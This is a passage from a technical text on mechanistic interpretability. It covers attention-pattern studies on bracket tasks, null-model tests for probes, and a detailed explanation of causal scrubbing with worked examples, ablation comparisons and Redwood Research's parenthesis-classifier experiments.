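Bracket tasks also have many solutions, which makes attention plots hard to interpret. With several types of bracket, as in ([]), the textbook method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. The last item determines which closing bracket may come next. Some researchers have seen attention heads that attend to the last unclosed bracket, which makes it look as if the model uses a stack.

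In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how typical such heads are. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to continue sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. They also trained networks from 40 random initialisations and compared their attention patterns on the same sequence. The average squared difference between two networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received position information. Completely random patterns differed by 2.85 on average, so the trained networks were only slightly more alike than random patterns are.

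Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically why the patterns can vary so much. They consider networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ be what a matching pair contributes to the second layer's attention output before normalisation. Under mild conditions, a network that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

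$$u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

The contributions of a matching pair of brackets must cancel out. If the same pair is inserted into a sequence β times, the output before normalisation becomes $v + \beta(u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}})$, where *v* comes from the rest of the sequence and includes the information about which bracket is still open. Unless $u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}}$ is zero, the second term swamps *v* as β grows, and the network can no longer predict which bracket to close.

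Many different attention patterns can satisfy this condition. Even a head that attends equally to every earlier position can satisfy it, and networks that Wen and colleagues restricted to such uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy. In the construction they use to prove that the condition is sufficient, a six-layer MLP after the attention step does the remaining computation, which an attention plot would not show.

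Two tests could have corrected the stack interpretation. One is to retrain the network from new random weights and see whether the pattern returns. The other is to try much longer inputs, which a network with a true stack algorithm should handle. When Wen and colleagues used sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, ordinary networks did far worse than on short sequences, and accuracy tended to be lower where matching pairs cancelled less completely.

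Wen and colleagues criticize conclusions drawn from single components, and say that their criticism doesn't contradict work that traces whole circuits. In the parenthesis classifier, the evenly spread attention of head 0.0 was informative only together with what the head writes for each token.

### When observation predicts behaviour

Attention patterns can still be useful evidence. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single type of parenthesis as balanced or unbalanced. Half the training strings were balanced. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and also broke the nesting rule, which is the horizon test read from the left, so a network could classify every training string correctly just by counting.

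All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting, such as ))((. Sixty-six networks accepted every string as balanced, as a network that only compared the counts would, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 relied on the first symbol alone, even though that rule would have failed on many of the familiar strings. The team suspects that this rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

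Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences using only strings of the familiar kind. They looked for heads whose attention patterns distinguish the positions where close parentheses have so far outnumbered open ones, and required a head to do this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

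Inspection succeeded here, because the researchers predicted behaviour on a type of input they hadn't used to find the heads. Part of the 96% was probably easy to achieve, as only 2% of the two-layer networks clearly favoured counting. But the association also held among the three-layer networks, whose behaviour varied much more.

The presence of these heads predicts that a network follows the nesting rule, but the heads don't always help carry it out. Li and colleagues tested their role by forcing every head to attend evenly to all earlier positions, and the result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend more to the faulty positions, and networks with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. A more common type attends more to faulty positions only if the string also ends in a faulty position, and otherwise favours the sound positions. Networks with this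 type became better at rejecting badly nested strings, which means the heads had been interfering with the rule.

On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The problem shows up only on strings where counting and nesting give different answers, and such strings are rare in Redwood's random data.

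Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour is a worthwhile goal even when the observed pattern isn't part of the mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes such predictions as valuable where labelled data are scarce, but says failures to generalise are still hard to detect. However, Li and colleagues learned what the heads predict by comparing hundreds of networks, which someone with a single network can't do.

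### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In its simplest example, all the weights of BERT, a language model, are randomised, yet some of the network's activity still correlates with whether a film review is positive or negative. A standard correction for multiple tests removes this result, but other false findings are harder to remove. A random network scrambles its input without erasing the information in it, so a probe can often recover a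 property that the network never learned to compute.

The proposed remedy is a null model, a network that shares the original's architecture but lacks the mechanism in question. The researcher applies her whole method to the trained network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$. She then applies it to *K* null networks, gets scores $T_1, \dots, T_K$, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{K+1}$$

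A small value means the null networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

This test considerably changes the conclusions from probes on the trained BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and this finding held up under the test. Much of this information was already in the embeddings, but by the final layers the trained network clearly outperformed versions in which everything after the embeddings was random.

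An untrained parenthesis classifier would probably produce a false finding too. With small random weights, a head attends almost evenly to the whole string, so its output is roughly an average of the token vectors. That average depends on the share of open parentheses, so a probe can recover $p_1$ from it, and $p_1$ gives most of the count( test. The upper triangular pattern of head 0.0 is much less likely to arise by chance, so it is better evidence that training produced a mechanism.

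Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that each of these comparisons tests something different. None of them shows that the network uses what it has learned. In the base-digit networks, the power $B^D$ easily passes such a comparison, because training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained networks' score and a perfect one. Yet patching in a different *B* at that position never changed the answer. Null models also can't show which of several accounts is right when all of them fit a trained network equally well, and neither can resampling tests.

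### Selective examples and claims that nothing could refute

Researchers' habits can lead them to keep believing a wrong account. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures. A researcher who looks through many plots may pick the clearest ones without meaning to, and she can read her expectations into an ambiguous plot.

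One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. If a map for a picture of a cat highlights the ears, people tend to accept that the network recognises cats by their ears. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that several popular methods produced almost the same maps after all the network's weights had been randomised. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network's decision.

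Selective examples could easily have made the attribution plot for the parenthesis classifier misleading. If the plot had shown only a few balanced strings and a few with unequal counts, head 2.0 would have looked like a clean count( detector. Morcos and Leavitt recommend showing where an example lies among all the others, along with a baseline and a number that others can check.

They also recommend asking what result would count against a claim, and they show how to strengthen a weak hypothesis in stages, which can also be done for head 2.1. "Head 2.1 is central to how the model handles nesting" is too vague for any experiment to refute. "Some head responds to horizon failures" is testable, but finding such a head doesn't show that it matters. "Removing head 2.1 will increase the loss" is a causal claim, but it would also be true if the head only detected whether the last parenthesis was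 open.

A stronger hypothesis, that head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test, makes a different prediction from the rival explanation that the head registers only the last parenthesis. The strings (()) and )(() have the same length, pass the count( test and end in a close parenthesis, but only the first passes the horizon test. Copying the head's output from the second string into the run on the first should change the answer to "unbalanced" if the stronger hypothesis is right, and should leave it unchanged if the rival is right.

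## Writing the account as a hypothesis and testing it by resampling

Copying one head's output between two hand-picked strings tests one claim about one head. A full account of the parenthesis model contains many claims, each of which allows a huge number of swaps. Causal scrubbing derives the allowed swaps from the account, makes them together on randomly chosen inputs, and produces a single number for how well the model's behaviour is preserved. Barez and colleagues list it, along with interchange interventions, as one of the two popular ways to verify a circuit. The researcher must first write the account precisely enough for a program to determine which swaps it allows.

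### Defining the behaviour

A formal hypothesis explains one number, the average of a function *f* over a dataset *D*. Usually *f* is the model's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x,y)], \qquad f(x,y) = \text{loss}(\text{model}(x),\, y)$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label. For the parenthesis classifier, this is the average loss of 0.0003 given earlier. Because *f* includes the loss, the computation graph takes the label as an input and ends at the loss rather than at the model's answer.

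The researcher can study other behaviours by changing *f* or *D*. For example, to find out how a language model continues repeated sequences, she can restrict *D* to passages that contain a repetition. The function *f* doesn't have to be a loss. Chan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image model that seems to detect curves, where *f* could measure how well the neuron's activation tracks the angle of the curve.

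She could instead compare the model's outputs before and after the swaps, input by input. Chan and colleagues prefer to compare average loss because the stricter comparison would require her to explain noise as well. For example, an account of the exact outputs of a network with random weights would have to cover every quirk, even though the network does nothing interesting. The drawback of using the average is that two models can have the same loss while making different mistakes.

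### The three parts of a hypothesis

The model graph, interpretation graph and correspondence form a triple (*G*, *I*, *c*), in which *G* must compute *f*. The correspondence must map the input of *I* to the input of *G*, and the output of *I* to the output of *G*. Two nodes of *I* can't share a node of *G*, and *G* must have an edge between the corresponding nodes wherever *I* has one.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers. Three nodes, A, B and C, can each read all three numbers, and a final node, O, combines their results into an answer.

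The proposed algorithm has one variable for "the first number is above 3", one for "the second number is above 3", and a third that is true if at least one of the first two is true. The correspondence assigns them to A, B and O.

No variable corresponds to C, so C should be unimportant. The interpretation graph has no edge from the second or third number to A's variable, so whatever A reads from those numbers should be unimportant too. Importance is a property of connections, so the first number is important to A but unimportant to B.

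The correspondence doesn't specify how an activation encodes its variable, so the test checks only whether the model can use a node's activation from either of two inputs that give the variable the same value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that detects whether the input is even. If the input is even, replacing the node's activation with one from another even input should leave the output unchanged.

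### Redrawing the model graph

A network's code rarely divides the computation into the parts the hypothesis describes, so the researcher usually redraws *G* as another graph that computes the same function. If later components use one head's output for two purposes, she can copy the head's node and assign each copy its own variable. If several heads compute one variable together, she can merge them into one node or copy the variable so that each head has its own. Keeping the heads separate makes the hypothesis a stronger claim, because the test can then take their outputs from different inputs, whereas it always takes the outputs of merged heads from the same input.

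The split into a guess and its error, shown earlier for an MLP, is particularly useful for head 0.0. The informal account predicts the head's output from the proportion *p* through the function φ, so she can write

$$a_{0.0} = \phi(p) + \big(a_{0.0} - \phi(p)\big)$$

and claim that only the first term matters. The test then computes φ(*p*) from the formula and takes the residual from a random other string. If the prediction is good, the residual contains nothing that later components need, and the loss barely changes. If it is poor, the residual still holds useful information, and shuffling it raises the loss. She can test a claim about a direction in the same way, by separating the part of an activation that lies along the direction from the rest.

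This freedom to rewrite the graph allows a hypothesis that explains nothing to pass any test. If a network never makes a mistake, *f* is zero on every input, so a graph that always outputs zero is extensionally equivalent to *f*. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. In practice, a reader has to check that the redrawn graph still follows the network's own computation.

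### Giving every path its own input

In a normal run, every activation comes from the same input. A test of the whole hypothesis needs activations from many inputs at once, and a node that feeds two later nodes may have to give each a different value. Treeification makes this possible by rewriting the model so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, and any node that lies on several paths appears several times. If all the copies of the input are the same, the treeified model gives the same output as the original.

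The program replaces an activation in the treeified model by changing the copies of the input that lead to it. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true" and a first number above 3, so A should do the same job on either. The program can put (8, 0, 4) on the branches that lead to A and keep (5, 6, 7) on the others.

When a node corresponds to a variable in the hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace the node's activation with one from any input that gives the variable the same value, and for unimportant connections it can use activations from any input in the dataset. It makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. *Causal Abstraction* points out that this means intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit.

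### The algorithm

The program starts at the output and works back towards the input. In the pseudocode below, `v` and `w` are nodes of the interpretation graph, and `w(x)` is the value of `w` on the input `x`.

```
scrub(v, x):
    if v is an input node: return its value on x
    r = random input from D
    for each parent u of c(v) in G:
        if u = c(w) for some parent w of v:      # important
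            x2 = random input from D with w(x2) = w(x)
            value[u] = scrub(w, x2)
        else:                                    # unimportant
            value[u] = activation of u on r
    return the result of c(v) on these values

score = average of scrub(output, x) over random x from D
```

Each run begins with a reference input *x*. For each important parent of the current node, the program draws a new input that agrees with the current reference on that parent's variable. It then repeats the procedure from that parent, using the new input as the reference. A node's unimportant parents all take their activations from one shared random input. Once the program has worked back to the input on every path, it computes the activations forwards and scores the answer against the label of *x*.

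Each new input has to agree on the parent's own variable, not just on the node that the parent feeds. The pseudocode in the draft by Chan and colleagues matches on the wrong node here, but their description is correct and the published post fixes the code. In the three-number example, if the inputs for A and B only had to agree that at least one number was above 3, A could get an input where only the second number was above 3, and B one where only the first was. Both would output "false", and the test would penalise a correct hypothesis.

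In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of the developers later asked whether something simpler would have worked. The answer was no, because scoring the whole explanation with a single number requires making all the interventions at once. For example, if a hypothesis wrongly omits two heads that back each other up, the loss may rise only when the program swaps both.

### An example by hand

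Suppose the three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely and independent. The model outputs "true" if the first digit is above 3 or the second is, and this is always the correct label. Let *f* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. (The usual logarithmic loss would be infinite for a model that is completely certain and wrong.)

Start with the correct hypothesis. The table follows one run.

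| Part of the model | What the new input must share | Input drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | nothing | (2, 7, 5) | label "true" |
| O | at least one of the first two digits above 3 | (8, 1, 0) | new reference for A and B |
| A | first digit above 3 | (6, 9, 3) | true |
| B | second digit not above 3 | (5, 3, 8) | false |
| C | nothing | (9, 9, 4) | ignored by O |

The program also resamples the digits that A and B receive, a step the table doesn't show. A keeps the first digit, 6, but gets its second and third digits from another random input, and B likewise keeps only its 3. O receives "true" from A and "false" from B and outputs "true", which matches the label.

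The second digit made the answer true in the reference input, whereas the first digit did so in the input drawn for O. The swap is allowed because, under the hypothesis, O represents only whether at least one digit is above 3. In every run, A and B give correct outputs on the input drawn for O, and that input has the same answer as the reference, so the error is 0.

The hypothesis that only the first digit matters has an interpretation graph with one variable, "the first digit is above 3", which feeds the answer. B is therefore unimportant and takes its activation from a random input.

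- The first digit of the reference is above 3, with probability 0.6. The label is "true", A reports "true", and the model answers correctly whatever B reports.
- The first digit is 3 or below, with probability 0.4. The label now depends on the reference's second digit, while the model's answer depends on the second digit of an unrelated input. Each is "true" with probability 0.6, so they disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

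The error rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192.

To put this on a scale, the researcher shuffles the outputs among the inputs to find how badly the model would do if its outputs were unrelated to the labels. Both digits are 3 or below with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so outputs and labels are each "true" with probability 0.84. After shuffling, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2688.

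The loss recovered by a hypothesis is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{shuffled}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{shuffled}}} \times 100\%$$

where each *E* is an average loss. The original model scores 100% and shuffled outputs score 0%. For the first-digit hypothesis, the formula gives (0.192 − 0.2688) / (0 − 0.2688) = 0.2857, or 28.6%.

A third hypothesis is close to the truth but has the wrong threshold for the first digit, with A detecting whether it is above 4. Errors can occur only when the reference has a first digit of 4 or below and a second digit of 3 or below, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In those cases the label is "true" only if the first digit is exactly 4, which happens one time in five. The program freely exchanges first digits from 0 to 4, so the model's answer is also "true" one time in five, independently of the label. The answer and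 the label therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064.

| Hypothesis | Error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First digit above 3 or second above 3 | 0 | 100% |
| First digit above 4 or second above 3 | 0.064 | 76.2% |
| First digit above 3 | 0.192 | 28.6% |
| Nothing in the model matters | 0.2688 | 0% |

Shuffling is a weak baseline. A model that always answered "true" would be wrong only 16% of the time, less often than the model is under the first-digit hypothesis. Chan and colleagues chose shuffling because they want to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

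A hypothesis can score 100% even if it specifies very little about how the model works. Suppose the researcher claims only that O gives the correct answer and has no variables for A and B. The program then draws one new input with the same answer and runs the whole model on it. The error is 0 for any model that gets the answers right, whatever A and B compute. The version with separate variables for A and B is more specific because it permits more swaps, and only it tests what A and B do.

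### Why the swaps are as random as possible

The treeified model takes many inputs at once, and causal scrubbing defines a probability distribution over them. Chan and colleagues prove that this distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all those in which each node of the interpretation graph receives combinations of values from its parents as often as it would on ordinary data. Causal scrubbing therefore removes every relationship between the inputs that this constraint doesn't require.

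In one step of the proof, we draw an input at random from the dataset and replace it with a random input that has the same value of some variable. The replacement has the same distribution as the original, because inputs with each value still turn up as often as before. Each input the algorithm picks is therefore, taken alone, an ordinary draw from the dataset, and only the relationships between inputs on different branches change.

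In the digit example, the correct hypothesis requires A and B to agree with the input drawn for O, but it doesn't require A's input to have any particular second digit, so the program chooses that digit at random. The total randomness equals the entropy of the algorithm's output plus the information that each step discards, so a variable that keeps only one yes-or-no fact about a long string allows many swaps.

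### Resampling compared with zero and mean ablation

Redwood's main argument for resampling is that it removes the information in an activation but keeps the activation's usual size and spread. There are other arguments for and against resampling.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the difference from mean ablation precisely: mean ablation uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of different activations. If *g* gives the loss for each value of the activation *Z*, the two methods measure

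$$g\big(\mathbb{E}_u[Z(u)]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_u\big[g(Z(u))\big]$$

where *u* is a random input. These can be very different. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 for reasons unrelated to the task, and a later component uses the square of that output, which is always 1. Mean ablation changes the square to 0 and may wreck the answer, so the first component appears to carry relevant information. Resampling leaves the square at 1.

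Chan and colleagues give two further examples. In one, a model predicts a number, and fixing an irrelevant component at its mean happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low.

The other example involves dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model normally relies on its first two modules but has learned to use a third when the second is inactive. Setting the second module's output to zero activates the third, so performance barely drops and the second module appears irrelevant. Resampling gives the second module an active but misleading output, so the third stays off and the loss rises. The developers concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

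*The Hydra Effect* considers resampling probably the most principled method, because every replacement occurs naturally and so preserves features such as the unusually large values in some activations. Resampling also lets the researcher control for a property of the input by choosing where the replacements come from. For example, if she resamples only from strings of the same length, a change in the loss can't be due to length.

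More recent work gives reasons for caution. A resampled activation is typically further from the original than the mean is. If activations vary around their mean with variance σ², replacing one with the mean moves it by σ on average (in the root-mean-square sense), while replacing it with an independent draw moves it by

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares resampling with standard ablation in a 12-block image model, tested on 50,000 images. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically by damage, but resampling did significantly more damage for seven of the blocks and significantly less for none. Some of the loss after a swap may therefore come from the size of the disturbance rather than from missing information.

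*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that no replacement is a neutral deletion. Suppose a unit outputs 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. Setting the output to zero exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it, because 0 is even further from 5 than 3 is. The mean is neutral only if the data contain about as many true statements as false ones. If 90% are true, the mean is 4.8, close to the value for "true". The effect of resampling depends on the pool of inputs that supply the replacements.

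No ablation method is consistently best on real circuits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different ablations find backup heads in GPT-2 Small, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. Conmy and colleagues' search worked best with zeros on two compiled networks, but zeros did worse than activations from corrupted inputs on a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Zeros left a circuit of 177 edges, compared with 98 for corrupted inputs, and the larger circuit also matched the model less well.

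Zero ablation remains in use, partly because it is simple. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. It also mentions optimal ablation, which uses the constant that raises the model's loss the least. However, replacing a component's activation with a constant can only test whether the component matters. To test the claim that A represents "the first digit is above 3", the researcher needs activations from inputs that share that property, which resampling supplies.

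### Choosing the data and the number of runs

The dataset determines what counts as good behaviour and which swaps the program can make. If the digit dataset contained only inputs whose second digit was 3 or below, the first-digit hypothesis would score 100%, because B would always output "false" and no swap could change that. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) recommends stating the distributions of inputs and interventions with any score, because changing either changes the claim.

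Each run of the scrubbed model is also a random sample, so the average has a margin of error. If each run scores between 0 and 1, as in the digit example, a standard bound gives the number of runs *n* needed to come within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough to estimate the score to within 0.05, and 18,445 to within 0.01. The bound assumes that the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. If she instead keeps checking and stops when the score looks good, she can use Asiaee's wider intervals, which remain valid under repeated checking. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so she would have to cap it before using this bound.

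### Sampling unimportant inputs together or apart

If a node has two unimportant parents, the program could take both of their activations from one random input or use a separate input for each. An informal account seldom makes clear which is right.

Whether a node's two parents are sampled from the same input or from different inputs can affect the result. For example, one parent might output *u* and the other −*u*, where *u* is +1 or −1 depending on something irrelevant, and the node might add them. The outputs always cancel in normal running, and they still cancel if both come from the same random input. If they come from different inputs, the sum is 0 half the time and +2 or −2 otherwise, and this noise could make the answer wrong. Sampling the parents separately therefore tests a stronger claim, that the relationship between them doesn't matter either.

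By default, Redwood Research uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a node, and a different one for each node. Sampling every parent separately would make the score depend on how the researcher drew the graph, because a layer's attention output can appear as one node or as one node per head. Redwood also wanted the activations that meet at a node to keep some of their usual relationships, although it wasn't sure which ones matter. Researchers can change the arrangement by merging or splitting nodes in *G*.

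### Properties that never match exactly

The program swaps activations only between inputs that give a variable exactly the same value. This suits yes-or-no properties, but not quantities that vary almost continuously. For example, head 0.0 should write nearly the same vector for proportions of 7/13 (about 0.538) and 13/24 (about 0.542), but the program would not swap the two activations. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to be this strict about swaps while accepting hypotheses that don't fully preserve the model's performance.

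The researcher can round the proportions into bands, or split off a predicted part as described above. Redwood also experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, making close matches likely and distant ones unlikely. A computer can then adjust the hypothesis gradually to improve it. But some conceptual questions remained open, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

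Rare properties cause a less visible problem. The reference input always matches itself, so if no other input in the dataset shares its value, the program "replaces" the activation with an identical one. The loss doesn't change, and the score looks good even though that part of the hypothesis went untested. In the extreme case, a variable records the entire input, so no swaps are possible. The researcher can catch this problem by counting how many different inputs are available for each value. If there are too few, and the task has simple rules, she can generate more with the property she needs.

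### Computational cost

Treeification can make the test very slow, because the number of paths grows much faster than the network. If the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, a path through the parenthesis classifier has three options at each attention layer (either of the two heads, or skipping the layer) and two at each MLP (going through it or skipping it). Over three layers, this makes (3 × 2)³ = 216 paths. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the same count gives (13 × 2)¹² paths, or nearly 10¹⁷, even though its graph has only about 11,600 edges.

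The program doesn't need to follow all of these separately. It gets the activations of unimportant parents from ordinary runs, so the work grows only with the number of paths in the interpretation graph. A commenter familiar with Redwood's work, replying to a question about the post, confirmed that the computation can still grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and said the team had tried several times to fix this. Conmy and colleagues call the method impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each path requires a partial run of the model.

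Their own search algorithm, ACDC, avoids the problem by testing only a very simple class of hypotheses. Components that the hypothesis treats as important keep their activations from the original input, as though their variables recorded the whole input, and all the others take theirs from a single second input. Two runs of the model supply all these activations, so each test is quick. Conmy and colleagues suggest using ACDC for a first, coarse search and causal scrubbing for a detailed test of what it finds.

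The parenthesis classifier is small enough to test in detail. The test of Redwood's most specific hypothesis about it combines up to 51 different inputs in a single run: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one for each position in the sequence), and one for everything else.

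## Testing and revising the account of the parenthesis model

Chan and colleagues already had an account of the parenthesis classifier from inspection when they ran causal scrubbing on it, and they knew that parts of the account didn't fit the attribution plot. They started with a short hypothesis about the three heads that feed the answer directly, then revised it in small steps and retested it after each one.

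The team made some revisions to improve accuracy, replacing the property assigned to a component with one closer to what the component computes, which should lower the loss. They made others to be more specific about how a component gets its result, which allows more swaps and usually raises the loss unless the addition is exactly right. They also sometimes made the hypothesis more comprehensive by including paths they had treated as unimportant or by restricting the swaps. This generally lowers the loss too, but the lower loss is weaker evidence of understanding because a test with fewer swaps is easier to pass.

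### The scale and the results

The team ran each test on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, drawing the strings from a set of 100,000 random ones. Two trivial hypotheses give the low and high ends of the scale for the loss. In experiment 0a, the whole model corresponds to one variable, "the string is balanced", so the program can exchange the model's answers only between strings with the same label, and the loss stays at 0.0003. In experiment 0b, the model's output corresponds to nothing, so the program shuffles all the answers and the loss rises to 4.30.

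A loss of 4.30 is very high for a question with two possible answers. The shuffled model is wrong 39% of the time, so the loss on each wrong answer averages about 11, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60,000 for the correct label. The classifier is extremely confident, so its scrubbed loss depends mainly on how often a swap turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Each percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.043 of loss.

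| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 0b | Shuffled outputs | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a with the count( test instead of equal count | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 traced back to head 0.0 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
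| 2b | 2a, with a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, with a separate string for each position that head 2.1 reads | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with the adjusted proportion | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a, with each position's vector split among four strings | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |
| 3d | 3a, with each position's vector split between two strings | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
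| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

These are the published figures. The 88% for experiment 2a looks like a small slip, since a loss of 0.55 works out at 87%.

### Equal counts or count(?

Experiment 1a tests the deliberately simple hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate whether the string has equally many open and close parentheses, that head 2.1 indicates whether it passes the horizon test, and that the string is balanced if it passes both tests. The hypothesis covers only what these heads add directly to the vector at position 0. The other seven terms in that vector (the embedding, the three MLPs, both heads in layer 0 and head 1.1) form a single unimportant node.

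Each run uses five strings. The program might draw these:

| Part of the model | What its string must share with the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, used only for its label | | `(())()` |
| Head 1.0 | result of the equal-count test | `)(()` |
| Head 2.0 | result of the equal-count test | `(()))(` |
| Head 2.1 | result of the horizon test | `()))` |
| The other seven terms | nothing | `)()(((` |

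The reference is balanced, but every string the model processes is unbalanced. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict "balanced", because each head gets a string that passes the test assigned to that head. The scrubbed model often predicted "unbalanced" instead. Its loss was 1.31 on balanced references and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

The swap for head 1.0 in this example can go wrong because the string it receives has equal counts but starts with a close parenthesis, and the attribution plot had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat such strings as unbalanced. Experiment 1b therefore assigns the `count(` test to both heads. The program can no longer give these heads a string like `)(()` when the reference is balanced, but it now can when the reference fails the `count(` test.

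The first change should reduce the loss if the heads do check the first parenthesis. The second could raise the loss on unbalanced references if strings like )(() push the answer towards "unbalanced" much less strongly than strings with unequal counts do. The team couldn't tell from the plot whether the two pushes were equally strong. The loss fell on both kinds of reference, to 0.65 for balanced ones and 0.18 for unbalanced ones, and loss recovered rose from 88% to 93%. The overall improvement of 0.22 is more than four times its standard error.

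The comparison clearly favours the count( test, but nothing in experiment 1a alone suggested that its property was wrong. Nobody knew in advance what a good score would be for this model, so 88% could have meant a nearly correct hypothesis with some noise. Equal count and count( give different results only for strings that have equal counts and start with a close parenthesis, so a hypothesis that confuses them is usually right. If the team had not already found the better property by inspection, they would have had little reason to look further.

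Chan and colleagues suggest looking for such errors by running a pair of tests that differ only in whether the program scrubs a particular component. The researcher can then see which of the strings given to that component did the most damage, but she still has to notice what those strings have in common. In experiment 1a, a pair of tests on head 2.0 should pick out strings that start with a close parenthesis.

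### Tracing the count( result back to head 0.0

In experiment 1b, head 2.0 receives a whole string, and everything before it in the network runs normally on that string. The test therefore checks what the head outputs but not how the model computes it. Experiment 2a adds the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on only two things, both at position 1: the output of head 0.0, which indicates whether the string passes the count( test, and the embedding, which indicates whether the first parenthesis is open. The hypothesis doesn't specify a route from head 0.0 to the later heads, so it covers all the paths between them.

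The program now combines ten strings in each run. It chooses five to match a property and draws the other five at random. For head 1.0, it first picks a string that gives the same count( result as the reference. It then picks a string for head 0.0 with that same result, and another for the embedding with the same first parenthesis. The embedding's string doesn't have to pass the count( test, even when the reference does.

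Loss recovered fell from 93% to 88% with the longer explanation, so it leaves something out. The team still considered it a reasonable approximation because it was much more detailed and kept most of the score.

A control experiment shows that little of that score depends on the new claim. The team replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string, which removes the information the heads need under the hypothesis. The model still recovered 84%, so only about four percentage points of the 88% come from giving head 0.0 a string with the right count( result. The difference is statistically significant, so head 0.0 does matter on these paths, but the 88% alone makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

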